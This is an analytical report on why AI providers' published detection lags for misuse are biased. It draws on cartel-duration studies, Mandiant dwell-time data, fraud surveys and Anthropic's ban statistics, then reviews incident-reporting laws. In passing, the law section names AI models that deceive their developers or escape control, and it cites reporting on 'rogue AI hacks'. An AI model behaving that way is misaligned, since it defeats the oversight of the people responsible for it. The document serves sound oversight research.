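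Uncertain start dates could matter more than this bias. Merino Troncoso applied Bryant and Eckard's method to 114 cartels that Spain's authorities detected between 2011 and 2016. With the earliest possible start and the latest possible end, the cartels lasted 7.7 years on average, which gives a 13% yearly chance of ending. With the latest start and the earliest end, they lasted 5.5 years, which gives an 18% chance.

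### Whether the reassurance carries over to AI misuse

Harrington and Wei suggest that their analysis could apply to other secret activity, such as drug gangs and counterfeiting rings. The reasoning about directions and the proof that durations can't separate the hazards also apply to AI misuse, but the finding that the bias is modest probably doesn't.

The main obstacle is operations that are almost impossible to catch. Harrington and Wei limited how much the chances of collapse and discovery could vary between cartels, because the average duration in their model would be infinite if too many cartels had almost no chance of either. This restriction is reasonable for price-fixing, where customers can complain and members can confess, but harder to defend for an AI service whose users range from careless scammers to intelligence agencies.

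In the worked example, the detection hazards have a standard deviation of 0.49 times their mean, which is well within the range that Harrington and Wei allowed. In their simulations, the average duration for caught cartels was never more than 20% too low, even when that ratio was 0.8. The average for caught operations in the worked example is 47% too low, because a fifth of all operations have a detection hazard close to zero. The smooth curves in the cartel model give almost no cartels a hazard that low.

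Such a mixture may not be detectable from the durations. In the worked example it is, because the caught cases have a standard deviation of 32 days, more than twice their mean. But that spread comes from the 40 quiet operations the provider catches. If it caught none of them, the bias would be at its worst, yet the list would have a mean and a standard deviation of 10 days, exactly what identical operations would produce. The average for all operations would have risen to 33 days.

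The cartel study also had a long observation period. Harrington and Wei had discovery records up to 2004 for cartels that formed by 1985, so even the last of them had almost 20 years to come to light. When they tried the same method on cartels formed between 1985 and 2004, the data barely changed their starting assumptions. They attributed this to the absence of long-lasting cartels from the data. Removing the 43 cartels that had lasted more than ten years from the original 224 had a similar effect, while dropping all the cartels from odd years had little effect on the results, even though it left only 121. AI services are only a few years old, so the cases of misuse that take longest to detect are the most likely to be missing.

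Harrington and Wei also chose a period when enforcement was fairly stable. They stopped at 1985 because the Department of Justice greatly expanded its leniency programme in 1993, offering full protection from prosecution to the first cartel member to confess. AI providers change their models and monitoring far more often than the Department changed its enforcement.

The bias for misuse could still be small if the two kinds of variation cancel. Suppose the worked example also included 1,000 people a year who break the rules briefly out of curiosity, with a detection hazard of 0.09 and an unnoticed-ending hazard of 0.91. They last one day on average, and the provider catches 90 of them. The mean lag of caught cases falls slightly, to 13.3 days, while the mean duration of all operations drops from 28 days to 14.5. The mean lag is now only 8% below the mean duration, although the provider is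 no better at catching quiet operations than before. Whether the overall bias is small can therefore depend on whether the analyst counts brief experiments as operations.

### Why a better detector can make the average lag rise

When a provider improves its monitoring, the new detector first finds the backlog of operations that had escaped notice.

At any moment in the worked example, about 55 quiet operations are running, and they have been running for 100 days on average. That equals the average total length of a quiet operation, because a long operation is more likely than a short one to be running on any given day. With constant hazards, the operations running on a given day last twice as long as the average quiet operation, and on average they are halfway through.

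Suppose the provider runs a single search that finds all 55. In a normal month it catches about 63 operations, with a mean lag of 15 days. The search adds 55 cases with a mean lag of 100 days. The mean lag for that month therefore more than triples, to about 54 days, even though the provider catches nearly twice as many operations as usual.

Anthropic's search for research efforts at adversarial state institutions was of this general kind. Even with exact start dates, such a search would measure lags only for the efforts running at the time, which tend to be the long ones.

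A permanent improvement in detection causes a similar jump, followed by a fall. In the next table, a new detector raises the detection hazard for quiet operations from 0.002 to 0.092 per day, so they too last 10 days on average. The table uses 30-day months.

| Period | Operations caught | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|
| A month before the new detector | 62 | 15 days |
| First month after | 117 | 50 days |
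| Second month | 76 | 14 days |
| Third month | 74 | 10 days |

The detector cuts the average duration of new operations from 28 days to 10. A reader who saw only the first month's cases would conclude that the monitoring had become much worse.

The number of caught cases helps distinguish a provider working through a backlog from one whose monitoring has deteriorated. When a provider works through a backlog, the average lag and the number of caught cases rise together. If its monitoring had deteriorated, the lag would rise while the number fell, at least at first. This check needs a full count of caught cases, which the published reports don't give. A change in the mix of cases can also move the average without any backlog.

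Cartel economists expect a similar rise and fall for a different reason. *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels with an Application to Evaluating Competition Policy* (Harrington and Chang, 2009) presents a model in which tougher enforcement makes the least stable cartels collapse at once, because collusion is no longer worth the risk to their members. Those cartels would have been short-lived anyway, so the ones left for the authorities to catch are more durable, and the average duration of caught cartels rises. It later falls, as the higher risk of detection shortens the remaining cartels too. Harrington and Chang therefore propose treating a short-run rise as a sign that a policy works. News of a wave of bans might have the same effect on AI misuse, by scaring off casual offenders and leaving the determined ones.

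The European data fit this pattern. *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels* (Zhou, 2011) examined 126 cartels that the European Commission caught. The Commission introduced a leniency programme in 1996 and strengthened it in 2002.

| When the cartel ended | Cartels | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1996 programme | 53 | 82 months |
| Between the two programmes | 40 | 93 months |
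| After the 2002 programme | 33 | 118 months |

Levenstein and Suslow also report that, among 81 international cartels convicted in the US or Europe since 1990, those that ended because a member applied for amnesty had lasted 10.3 years on average, compared with 8.1 years for the whole group.

These figures can't show whether the long durations come from a backlog or from the collapse of fragile cartels, and part of Zhou's evidence follows from how the groups are defined. Cartels that began before the 1996 programme and ended after the 2002 one had lasted 190 months on average, but none of them could have lasted less than 67. The later fall in duration is even weaker evidence. Cartels that formed after the 2002 programme averaged 31 months, but there were only five of them, and Zhou included only cartels that had ended by April 2008, a cutoff that would by itself make their durations short.

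### Operations found after they have ended

An operation that ends unnoticed remains undetected unless the provider finds it later, as may have happened with the stolen key. In that case, its detection lag is longer than its duration.

Cartels often end without being caught. Gärtner and Zhou (2012), in *Delays in Leniency Application*, studied European cartel cases from 1996 to 2012. In more than three quarters of the cases with a leniency application, the first member to apply did so after the cartel had ended, and in nearly 40% at least a year after. More than half of the first applications came after the European Commission had raided the companies and therefore knew about the cartels, so these delays are not detection lags.

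Suppose the provider in the worked example searches its last 30 days of logs and finds every quiet operation that stopped unnoticed during that period. It would find about 13. On average, they had lasted 100 days and ended 15 days before the search, so the mean lag from start to discovery is 115 days. An estimate of harm should use the 100 days, because the actors did nothing on the service after they stopped, but an assessment of the monitoring should use the full 115.

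Finding ended operations also reduces survivorship bias. In Harrington and Wei's model, the bias disappears if the authorities discover every cartel that collapses, because the list of caught cartels is then complete. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days has only 30 days to find an operation that has stopped, unless it flagged some of the activity or an outsider kept evidence.

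## How a changing mix of cases moves the average lag

A provider's average lag can also change because the misuse changes. If kinds of operation that take longer to detect make up a larger share of the total, the average rises, even if the provider catches each kind as fast as before. The case mix of a set of cases is the share of each kind of operation in it.

### Same monitoring, different averages

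In the worked example, 20% of new operations are quiet. Each year the provider catches 720 conspicuous operations with a mean lag of 10 days and 40 quiet ones with a mean lag of 100 days, so the overall mean is

(720 × 10 + 40 × 100) / 760 = 14.7 days.

Now suppose the quiet share rises to 40%, while the total stays at 1,000 a year and none of the hazards change. The provider still catches 90% of conspicuous operations, now 540 out of 600, and 20% of quiet ones, now 80 out of 400. Once the new mix has settled, the mean is

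(540 × 10 + 80 × 100) / 620 = 21.6 days.

The average lag has risen by almost half, although the provider is as good at catching each kind of case as before. The number of caught cases has also fallen, from 760 to 620, as it would if the monitoring had got worse.

| What changes | Conspicuous caught (mean lag) | Quiet caught (mean lag) | Mean lag of all caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 720 (10 days) | 40 (100 days) | 14.7 days |
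| Quiet share rises to 40% | 540 (10 days) | 80 (100 days) | 21.6 days |
| Conspicuous operations double | 1,440 (10 days) | 40 (100 days) | 12.4 days |
| Quiet share rises to 40% and detection improves | 552 (8 days) | 144 (80 days) | 22.9 days |

If a wave of crude scams doubles the number of conspicuous operations, the average lag makes the monitoring look better than it is. In the bottom row, the detection hazard rises from 0.09 to 0.115 a day for conspicuous operations and from 0.002 to 0.0045 for quiet ones. The provider catches both kinds sooner and misses fewer of each, yet this row has the longest average lag in the table, partly because the better monitoring catches more quiet operations, which have long lags.

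The median is steadier in this example, rising only from 7.4 to 8.3 days when the quiet share doubles, because most caught operations are still conspicuous. But medians can also move a lot when the mix changes, as they have for network intrusions.

### Fifteen years of dwell times

Mandiant has published the median dwell time of intruders for every year since 2011. The full series is in Kutscher's 2026 report.

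| Year | Median, all cases (days) | Victim found the intruder (days) | Someone else told the victim (days) | Share found by the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | | | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | | | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | | | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | | | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
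| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

The sample consists of Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks, so it leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed and those that victims handled without Mandiant. The yearly figures also don't all cover calendar years. According to Mandiant (2022), the 2020 figure covers October 2019 to September 2020, and the 2021 figure covers the following 15 months.

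The sample has also changed a great deal since 2011. That year's edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends* was based mainly on economic espionage and on crimes such as the theft of credit card data, and outsiders had alerted 94% of the victims. Dwell times appear to have fallen by 97%, from 416 days in that edition to 14 days in 2025. Espionage cases alone had a median of 122 days in 2025, which would be a fall of 71%. That comparison is also rough, since the 2011 sample included ordinary criminals, but the cases it compares are more alike.

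The median lag rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the increase largely to long-term espionage and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. The IT-worker cases had a median of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8%, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%.

A change in the mix is therefore a plausible explanation, but these are shares of groups, not investigations, so outsiders can't repeat the worked example's arithmetic. Kutscher also suggests that attackers are getting better at evading defences, in which case some kinds of intrusion really are taking longer to find. To separate the two explanations, a reader would need the median and the number of cases for each kind of intrusion in both years.

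Sorting the cases by who discovered the intrusion makes the increase look stranger.

| Who discovered the intrusion | Share in 2024 | Median in 2024 | Share in 2025 | Median in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 43% | 10 days | 52% | 9 days |
| An outside organization, such as the police | 43% | 26 days | 34% | 26 days |
| The attacker announced it | 14% | 5 days | 14% | 7 days |

The medians, which for 2024 come from Mandiant's previous edition, barely changed. More victims found the intruder themselves, which is faster than waiting for an outsider. The overall median rose by three days, even though a reader would expect a fall from this table alone.

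This is possible because a group's median gives little information about its other cases. If the slower half of the cases that victims discovered themselves had taken even longer to discover, or the cases just under the median had been closer to it, the group's median would be the same but the overall median could be different. Means are easier to combine because the overall mean can be calculated exactly from each group's mean and number of cases.

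The table also casts doubt on an increase that Kutscher calls significant, from 11 days to 25 for intrusions that victims learned about from someone else. The 11-day figure, for 2024, appears to include cases where the attacker sent a ransom note, while the 25-day figure appears to exclude them. When outside organizations alone are counted as the source of the notification, the median was 26 days in both years.

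### When the attacker ends the secrecy

Ransomware attackers typically encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, so they have to reveal themselves to get paid. Attackers announced the intrusion in 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, and the median dwell time in those cases was five days. This dwell time measures how long the criminals took to prepare, so it would halve if they worked twice as fast, even if defences did not improve.

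Victims who found ransomware intruders themselves took longer, with a median of 12 days. If an attacker strikes on day 5, the victim can't find the intruder on day 12, so the slower discoveries can come only from intrusions in which the attacker took longer to strike. The longer median therefore doesn't mean that these victims were worse at detection than those who waited for the ransom note.

Ransomware had its clearest effect on the overall median lag in 2020, when it fell from 56 days to 24. SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* reports that ransomware's share of investigations rose from 14% to 25% that year. The median was 5 days for ransomware cases and 45 days for all others.

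These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the growth of ransomware lowered the median. SecurityWeek also reports that 78% of ransomware cases had dwell times of 30 days or less. Suppose dwell times for ransomware and for other cases each follow a lognormal distribution, a common curve for durations with a long tail, fitted to these numbers. If ransomware had stayed at 14% of cases, the 2020 median would then have been about 32 days instead of 24. The growth of ransomware would therefore explain about a quarter of the fall from 56 days to 24. The rest could come from better detection, faster attackers or other changes in the mix.

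The regional figures also suggest that the mix of cases affected the median. In the Americas, where ransomware made up more than 27% of cases and had a median of three days, the overall median fell from 60 days to 17. In the Asia-Pacific region, ransomware became less common and the median rose from 54 days to 76.

Ransomware can't explain the whole long-term decline, because dwell times for other intrusions have fallen too. Their median dropped from 45 days in 2020 to 36 in 2021, according to Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises*. By 2025 it was no more than 30 days, since 59% of those intrusions were discovered within 30 days. But these other intrusions are a mix of espionage, theft and fraud, so changes in that mix may also explain part of the decline.

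A company can also change the mix by adding a new source of cases. The security company Sophos (2025) announced, in a statement reprinted by The Iskandarian, that the median dwell time in its cases had fallen from four days to two. Sophos attributed the fall largely to adding cases from its managed detection and response service, which monitors customers' networks. Intrusions into professionally monitored networks are likely to have short dwell times, so adding them would lower the median even if detection had not improved anywhere.

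A year later, Sophos (2026) reported that the median had "declined to three days", although its previous headline figure was two days. The two reports presumably use different sets of cases.

### AI misuse that reveals itself

In AI misuse, the closest equivalent of a ransom note is harm that becomes public or a complaint from a victim. People who lose money to a scam may report it, and a company whose AI key has been stolen may notice a very large bill. An extortion demand from a group such as ShinyHunters could also prompt an investigation that leads back to a stolen key. In each case, the lag depends mostly on how soon the harm becomes visible.

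Suppose the worked example also included 240 operations a year that cause such obvious harm that a victim complains to the provider after two days on average. The provider now has 1,000 caught cases, and their mean lag is

(760 × 14.7 + 240 × 2) / 1,000 = 11.7 days.

The average has fallen by three days, but the provider's monitoring found none of the added cases, and the victims had already suffered the harm.

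Complaints can also raise the average. Victims of a scam may not know that the scammer used AI, or which company's model it was, and the targets of covert surveillance may never know that anyone is watching them. If outsiders eventually uncover such an operation, the lag could be very long. Mandiant's data show a similar difference, with a median of 26 days when an outside organization reported the intrusion and 9 when the victim found it. Outsiders can usually report only what the victim's own monitoring has missed so far, so their cases are likely to be slower.

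If a provider starts accepting more outside tips, its average lag could rise because it learns about operations it would otherwise have missed.

### What the fraud examiners' figure measures

Workplace fraud typically goes undetected for much longer. In ACFE's surveys, the median time from a fraud's start to its detection fell from 18 months in 2016 to 16 in 2018, 14 in 2020 and 12 in 2022, and stayed there through 2026.

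The way ACFE collects its cases probably makes the lag look longer. ACFE asked certified fraud examiners to describe the single largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Of the 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible.

Frauds that last longer tend to cost more, so asking examiners for their largest case favours long frauds. An examiner who had investigated 20 frauds would report only one of them, and 29% of respondents had investigated more than 20 in the previous two years. The 12-month median therefore comes from large, solved cases, and the median for all the frauds these examiners investigated is probably shorter.

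The median also varies with the kind of fraud and the person who commits it. It is 9 months for theft of cash on hand and 24 for falsified financial statements. Frauds by ordinary employees last a median of 8 months, compared with 23 for those by owners and executives. If examiners reported more cases involving executives, the overall median could rise without any company becoming slower at catching fraud.

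How long frauds lasted varies just as much by detection method. Frauds found through surveillance or monitoring had lasted 6 months, while those that victims learned about from law enforcement had lasted 24 months. ACFE concludes that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones.

But the methods catch different kinds of fraud. The median loss was $66,000 in cases found by surveillance or monitoring and at least $500,000 in cases reported by law enforcement. Large frauds by people with the power to hide them may take two years to discover under any system, and a company that installed more monitoring might only catch more small thefts. Both medians are also based on few cases, since ACFE's detailed breakdown of losses includes only 34 found by surveillance or monitoring and 32 reported by law enforcement.

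### What a provider should report

An AI provider should publish its lags separately for each kind of misuse and each route of discovery, with the number of cases for each figure. It should at least distinguish between its own monitoring, tips from other companies or researchers, and complaints from victims. It should also report one-off searches of old activity separately, because they can add many cases with long lags at once.

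With these figures, a reader can hold the mix fixed. In the scenario where the quiet share rises and detection improves, the overall mean goes up from 14.7 to 22.9 days. Applying the new lags to the original numbers of caught cases gives

(720 × 8 + 40 × 80) / 760 = 11.8 days.

This adjusted average correctly shows an improvement. If only the quiet share changes, the same calculation gives 14.7 days, correctly showing no change.

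The adjustment works only if the categories are narrow enough. A category for "cyber misuse" could contain both a teenager asking for a password stealer and a state espionage group, and a shift from the first to the second would look like slower detection. The provider should also use the same categories in every report, or recalculate the old figures when it changes them.

Readers can't combine the medians of different categories, so the provider could also give each category's mean, or the number of cases it detected within a day, a week, a month and six months. Mandiant already gives percentages of this kind for dwell time. With counts, a reader could add up categories, compare periods with different mixes, and see when an apparent trend depends on three or four cases.

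## How providers choose which cases to publish

Providers publish no breakdown of this kind for AI misuse. They describe a few cases at length. Anthropic (2026) also reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, but its September 2026 report describes only a small number of operations, chosen because they were notable or new.

### What the ban counts measure

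The number of bans is a poor measure of the number of misuse operations. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for January to June 2025. The table also covers the half-years before and after, and shows how often appeals succeeded.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
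| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose more than sixteenfold in a year, but misuse may have grown much less. In the August 2025 edition, Anthropic named only violations of its Usage Policy, which covers harmful uses, as grounds for a ban. The current edition also lists violations of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries may use Claude. The 11.4 million bans could therefore include people in unsupported countries who only wanted help with homework.

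The longer list of grounds can't explain the whole increase, because Anthropic already used it for the second half of 2025, when it banned 1.45 million accounts. Anthropic may have begun enforcing those grounds more strictly in 2026, or it may have received many more automated sign-ups. Outsiders can't tell without a count of bans for each ground.

Some of the bans were also mistakes. Anthropic overturned 42,000, or 0.4% of all bans in the period but 11% of appealed bans. If 11% of all bans were mistaken, the total would be 1.2 million. That is probably too high, since people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, but many of them may have opened an account elsewhere instead of appealing.

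Even a correct count of accounts banned for misuse wouldn't show how many operations were caught, because one operation can use many accounts. But the published cases are clearly a tiny share of what Anthropic catches. If only one ban in 10,000 closed a single-account operation as organised as those in the September report, Anthropic would have caught 1,140 such operations in six months, and a report on 30 of them would cover less than 3%.

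Whole categories of quickly detected misuse never become case studies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for child abuse material. Of these, 84% came from hash matching, which compares uploaded files with known abuse images and can recognise a match almost immediately. The September report covers seven kinds of harm, but child abuse material is not among them.

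### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has published one much larger set of cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of them and Anthropic's investigators found others. The paper matches a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques.

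The study shows how selection can affect a trend, but it gives no onset or detection dates, so it can't be used to estimate detection lag. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100, based on the threat the actor posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

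Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards more dangerous activities, but they note that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Better detection could in principle explain the whole increase. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk accounts are active in each half of the year. In the first half, 400 low-risk and 200 higher-risk accounts end up in the study, so the higher-risk share is 33%. If better detection raises the higher-risk count to 510 in the second half and the low-risk count stays at 400, the share rises to 56%, although the attackers haven't changed.

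For that to happen, a higher-risk account's chance of being in the study would have to rise about two and a half times relative to a low-risk account's. That is a large change for six months, but it is possible for a company that keeps adding classifiers.

As further evidence of a real shift, Guru and colleagues note that attackers used Claude more often to list the accounts on a network they had entered, and less often to write malware or phishing messages. But a detector that had become better at recognising activity inside a victim's network would produce the same pattern. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by running the same detector on logs from both halves of the year, if it still has them.

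The problem will be worse if Anthropic repeats the study. It has used the results to improve its detection of the highest-risk actors, so their share of banned accounts should rise next year even if attackers' behaviour stays the same.

The study also left out accounts without enough detail to classify, which probably biases the sample toward long operations. The median account had used 16 techniques, and an actor whom Anthropic bans after two requests can't show that many. In the worked example, suppose investigators need five days of activity to classify an operation. The provider catches 760 operations a year, but only about 475 last that long. Their mean lag is 22 days, compared with 14.7 for all caught cases.

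### How the choice of cases changes the average

Let *f*(*t*) be the density of lags among caught cases, and let *w*(*t*) be the chance that the provider publishes a caught case with a lag of *t* days. The density of lags among published cases is

f(t) w(t) / ∫ f(u) w(u) du.

The integral rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. If *w* is the same for every lag, it cancels and the published cases have the same distribution as the caught ones. In general, the difference between the two means is

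mean of published cases − mean of caught cases = Cov(w, T) / w̄,

where *w̄* is the overall share of caught cases that the provider publishes. The published average is too high if slower cases are more likely to appear, and too low if they are less likely to.

The provider can create this bias without ever looking at the lags. Suppose the provider in the worked example publishes 10% of its 40 quiet cases a year (mean lag 100 days), because they involve skilled actors, and 0.1% of its 720 conspicuous ones (mean lag 10 days). On average it publishes 4 quiet cases and 0.72 conspicuous ones a year, with a mean lag of

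(4 × 100 + 0.72 × 10) / 4.72 ≈ 86 days.

The choice depends only on the kind of operation, but quiet operations are published more often and make up most of the slow cases. A case with a lag of 100 days therefore has a 9.8% chance of publication, compared with less than 0.2% for a case caught on its first day.

Now suppose a different provider prefers simple scams that its customers will recognise. It publishes 0.1% of quiet cases and 1% of conspicuous ones, and the mean is

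(0.04 × 100 + 7.2 × 10) / 7.24 ≈ 10.5 days.

Both providers have the same monitoring and catch the same operations, but one appears to take eight times as long as the other to catch them. The medians also differ, at 53 and 7 days.

Catching operations that never stopped would take 109 days. The first provider's 86 days is closer to that than the true average for caught cases is, but only by coincidence. Selective publication can offset the error from leaving out uncaught operations, but the two errors need not be the same size, and for the second provider they add together.

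### Reasons to publish or withhold a case

Anthropic is most open about choosing cases for their novelty, which probably makes detection lags in published cases longer. A provider's classifiers learn from past misuse, so they should be slower to detect new methods. Notable actors such as intelligence agencies also tend to be careful, which fits the long dwell times of espionage cases in Mandiant's data.

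But a case can also be notable because of what the actor wanted. A provider presumably watches most closely for attempts to get help with biological weapons, so it may catch one on the first request and still consider it one of the year's most important cases. Publishing that case would lower the average time that published cases went undetected.

Both companies also say they publish to help others. OpenAI wants its industry and wider society to better identify and avoid the threats it describes, and Anthropic hopes other developers will recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. A useful case study needs detail about the actor's tools, targets and methods, and an operation that ran for months leaves more of that detail than one that lasted a few hours.

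This preference for detail can have a large effect. If a case's chance of publication were proportional to its lag, a 100-day case would be ten times as likely to appear as a 10-day one. In the worked example, the mean lag of published cases would then be 84 days. Quiet cases would make up over a third of published cases instead of 5%, and the mean lag within each kind would double.

A provider might also withhold a useful case because describing it would teach attackers how to avoid detection. The effect on published lags depends on which detection methods the provider wants to protect. If a new detector has just uncovered a backlog of old operations and the provider withholds those cases to protect it, the published lags will be too short.

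Ongoing investigations can delay or prevent publication. Police may ask a provider to stay silent while they look for suspects, or the provider may be watching for the same actor to return. Complicated cases are likely to take longest to investigate, and if they also took longest to detect, the latest report will include too few cases with long detection lags. Some of these cases may appear a year later, so comparing a new report with an old one may be misleading.

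Providers have a reason to publish fast cases and leave out slow ones, because stopping a fraud within a day helps their reputation and missing one for a year hurts it. If the chance of publication halves with every 100 days of lag, the mean published lag in the worked example falls from 14.7 to 11 days, and the mean for quiet cases falls from 100 to 59 days. Growth in misuse causes the same distortion, and no one can tell the two effects apart using only the published lags.

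A provider can also protect its reputation by publishing a case without its start date. Such a case can't be used to estimate lag. If providers omit start dates mainly when the delay was long, the average lag of the dated cases will be too low, even if providers chose fairly which cases to publish. Dates may also be missing for innocent reasons, such as deleted logs, so a missing date isn't evidence that a provider is hiding something.

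A company's policy aims can affect which cases it publishes. A company that wants stricter rules for AI has a reason to publish alarming cases, including some that ran for months, while one that wants to show that voluntary safeguards are enough has a reason to publish cases it stopped early. A company can hold both positions on different topics, and outsiders cannot observe how much these aims influence its choice.

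Novelty and detail probably have the most influence on which cases Anthropic publishes, because the company says it considers novelty and every long case study needs detail. Both suggest that the published cases took longer to detect than the average caught case. However, this is a judgement about motives, and no outsider has compared the published cases with the rest.

### What readers can conclude without knowing the selection

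One cautious approach is to assume nothing about the unpublished cases. Suppose the provider publishes a share *r* of its caught cases, and *P*(*t*) is the fraction of published cases with a lag of at most *t* days. In one extreme, every unpublished case took longer than *t* days, and in the other, none did. The fraction of all caught cases with a lag of at most *t* days must therefore lie between

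r P(t) and r P(t) + (1 − r).

These limits are called worst-case bounds. The median lag is the point where the fraction reaches one half. If the provider publishes 80% of its cases, the lower limit reaches one half when *P*(*t*) is 62.5%, and the upper limit when *P*(*t*) is 37.5%. The median for all caught cases must then lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the published lags.

The next table applies this to the worked example, assuming that the published cases happen to be representative but that the reader doesn't know this.

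| Share of caught cases published | Limits on the median lag of all caught cases |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 days exactly |
| 95% | 6.9 to 8.0 days |
| 80% | 5.0 to 10.6 days |
| 60% | 1.9 to 20.4 days |
| Under 50% | None |

If the provider publishes less than half of its caught cases, the published lags put no useful limit on the median lag of all caught cases. The unpublished cases are the majority, and they could all have been caught within a minute or all after a year. The only remaining limit is the age of the service, because no lag can be longer than that. Publishing more cases doesn't help unless the published share also rises. For example, 10,000 published lags would not usefully limit the median if the provider had caught 30,000 operations.

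Anthropic, OpenAI and Google almost certainly publish far less than half of the misuse cases they catch, so their published cases don't narrow the worst-case bounds on the median time that misuse goes undetected.

Published cases can still show that some misuse went undetected for a long time. If a provider caught 1,000 operations and published five that each took more than 100 days to detect, at least 0.5% of its caught cases took that long. One well-dated case that took longer than a week to detect can disprove a claim that the provider catches everything within a week, but quickly detected cases can't prove that claim, however many there are, while most cases remain unpublished.

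### Testing how much the selection matters

Worst-case bounds allow for implausible selection, such as a provider publishing every case it caught quickly and none it caught slowly. A sensitivity analysis shows how strong the selection would have to be to change the conclusion. The analyst picks a measure of selection, tries a range of values for it and reports the estimate for each.

Take the provider whose published cases have a mean lag of 86 days. Suppose readers can tell which published cases are quiet and which are conspicuous, but don't know how the provider chose them. Let *k* be the number of times more likely it is to publish a quiet case than a conspicuous one. To undo the selection, the analyst divides the number of published quiet cases by *k*:

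mean of caught cases = (4 × 100 / k + 0.72 × 10) / (4 / k + 0.72).

| Assumed value of *k* | Estimated mean lag of caught cases |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 86 days |
| 10 | 42 days |
| 30 | 24 days |
| 100 (the true value) | 14.7 days |
| 300 | 11.6 days |

The table doesn't show which row is right, but the average caught case took more than 30 days only if *k* is below about 19. A skeptic can argue that a skilled espionage group is far more than 19 times as likely to get a case study as any one of thousands of crude scams. The provider could settle the question by publishing how many cases of each kind it caught, without describing any more of them.

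The calculation assumes that slow cases are no more likely to be published than quick ones of the same kind. If the chance of publication is instead proportional to lag within each kind, the published means of 100 and 10 days are twice the true ones, and every estimate in the table should be halved. The analyst can vary this assumption too, but varying more assumptions widens the range of answers.

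The calculation also needs at least some published cases of every kind. If a provider never publishes conspicuous cases, no value of *k* can correct for their absence, because the published data contain no lags from such cases to reweight. An analyst would have to get those lags from another source.

In real reports, even the published cases lack exact lags. A sensitivity analysis would therefore have to combine a range of selection strengths with a range of possible dates for each case, and the resulting range would probably be too wide to rank providers.

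### Whether reporting laws help

A legal duty to report could replace the provider's choice with a fixed rule. California has such a law, New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Whether these laws help measure detection lag depends on which incidents they cover and which dates providers must report.

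| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| When the deadline starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe it | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Dates required | Date of the incident | Date of the incident | Start and end of the incident |
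| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What the public gets | Yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly summary from 2028 | No incident reports required |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers very little of the misuse in providers' reports. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving their frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Three of the four kinds of incident concern stolen model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its developer. Misuse falls mainly under the fourth, harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

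Besides causing harm on this scale, the incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that escapes control, or a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Even a billion-dollar theft might not count if a hacker directed Claude step by step, because the hacker would be providing that oversight. No provider attributes harm on this scale to any of the fifteen published cases examined earlier.

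*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside the law's narrow scope, which the law's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, considers a mistake. The requirements may change, since *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

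The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines critical safety incidents in the same way, so it will miss the same misuse. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter and harder to postpone. A developer could delay a report in California by arguing that it suspected an incident but had not yet discovered one. In New York, the deadline starts running once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, confirms that the "reasonable belief" wording is in the final act.

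Both deadlines limit only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it to the state, not detection lag. A developer that takes two years to discover an incident and reports it the next day has complied.

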